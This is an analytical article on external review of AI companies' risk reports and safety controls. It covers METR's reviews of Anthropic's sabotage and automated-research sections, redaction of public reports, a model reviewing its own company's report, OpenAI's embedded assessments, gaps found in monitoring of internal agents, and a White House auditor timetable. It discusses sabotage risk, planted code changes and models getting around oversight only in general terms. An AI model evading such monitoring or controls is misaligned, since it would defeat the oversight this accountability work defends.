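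Access to the unredacted copy matters because companies remove details from the public versions. In Anthropic's February risk report, even the title of one appendix is redacted. Some redaction is reasonable because details of security controls could help an attacker, but it could also conceal a weak control from readers of the public report. A reviewer with the full text can at least say whether the missing parts support the company's argument.

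Companies may also revise a report after the reviewer has read it. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report and published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended reading the review of the first version, which shows what the company originally wrote.

METR was more critical of the February risk report's section on the danger of AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text. Given this published criticism, METR evidently does not just endorse whatever the company sends. But neither review measured how often Anthropic's staff or its monitoring would catch a harmful code change.

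Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the Trust had not done so at the time.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and the codebase, and asked it to review the company's risk report. Few outsiders get that much access, so the model might find errors they would miss. But a review by the company's own model isn't independent. The report is more persuasive where it goes against Anthropic's interests, such as where it raises the rating of the risk from misaligned models because of the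 recent incidents. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating and that the increase reflected uncertainty.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first groups to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include secure on-site work, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to settle disputes. By talking to employees, reviewers could learn whether people follow a rule in practice. The publication terms will also matter, because the public learns little from a critical finding if the company can delay it for long.

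Testing a control directly gives the best evidence of whether it works. In October 2026 METR reported that an outside test had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Outsiders have so far confirmed more about failures than about the controls meant to prevent them. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, each took part in independent reporting on the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI is the only source for its 35-second halt, compulsory security scan and September response times, and Anthropic is the only source for the statement that engineers review Claude's changes before merging them. The September times are easy to believe, because a company has little reason to invent a delay of two and a half hours. The claims about everyday review are harder to assess. Even if true, they don't show how carefully people read the changes, and neither company appears to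 have published how often its human reviewers catch planted changes.

### The White House timetable

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors. On 3 December 2026, they met members of the Trump administration's AI task force and set dates for carrying out an accord they had signed with the administration. The task force had adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

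*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says each company is to set up its own team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. By then, the companies are also to announce a process for introducing internal controls, partly "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They committed to having minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of each board meet by that date to review compliance.

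The accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Existing law covers only part of the problem. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models the company has released, but it applies to internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight.

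The dates leave less than a month to hire an auditor, and the auditor is due a month before the standards, so it may have to start work before there is an agreed standard to test against. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but they follow public standards and answer to a supervisor, the PCAOB. The White House's announcement, as Reuters reported it, names no equivalent supervisor for the AI auditors. The control requirement it quotes covers which systems a model may access, but not who has to approve the code a model writes.
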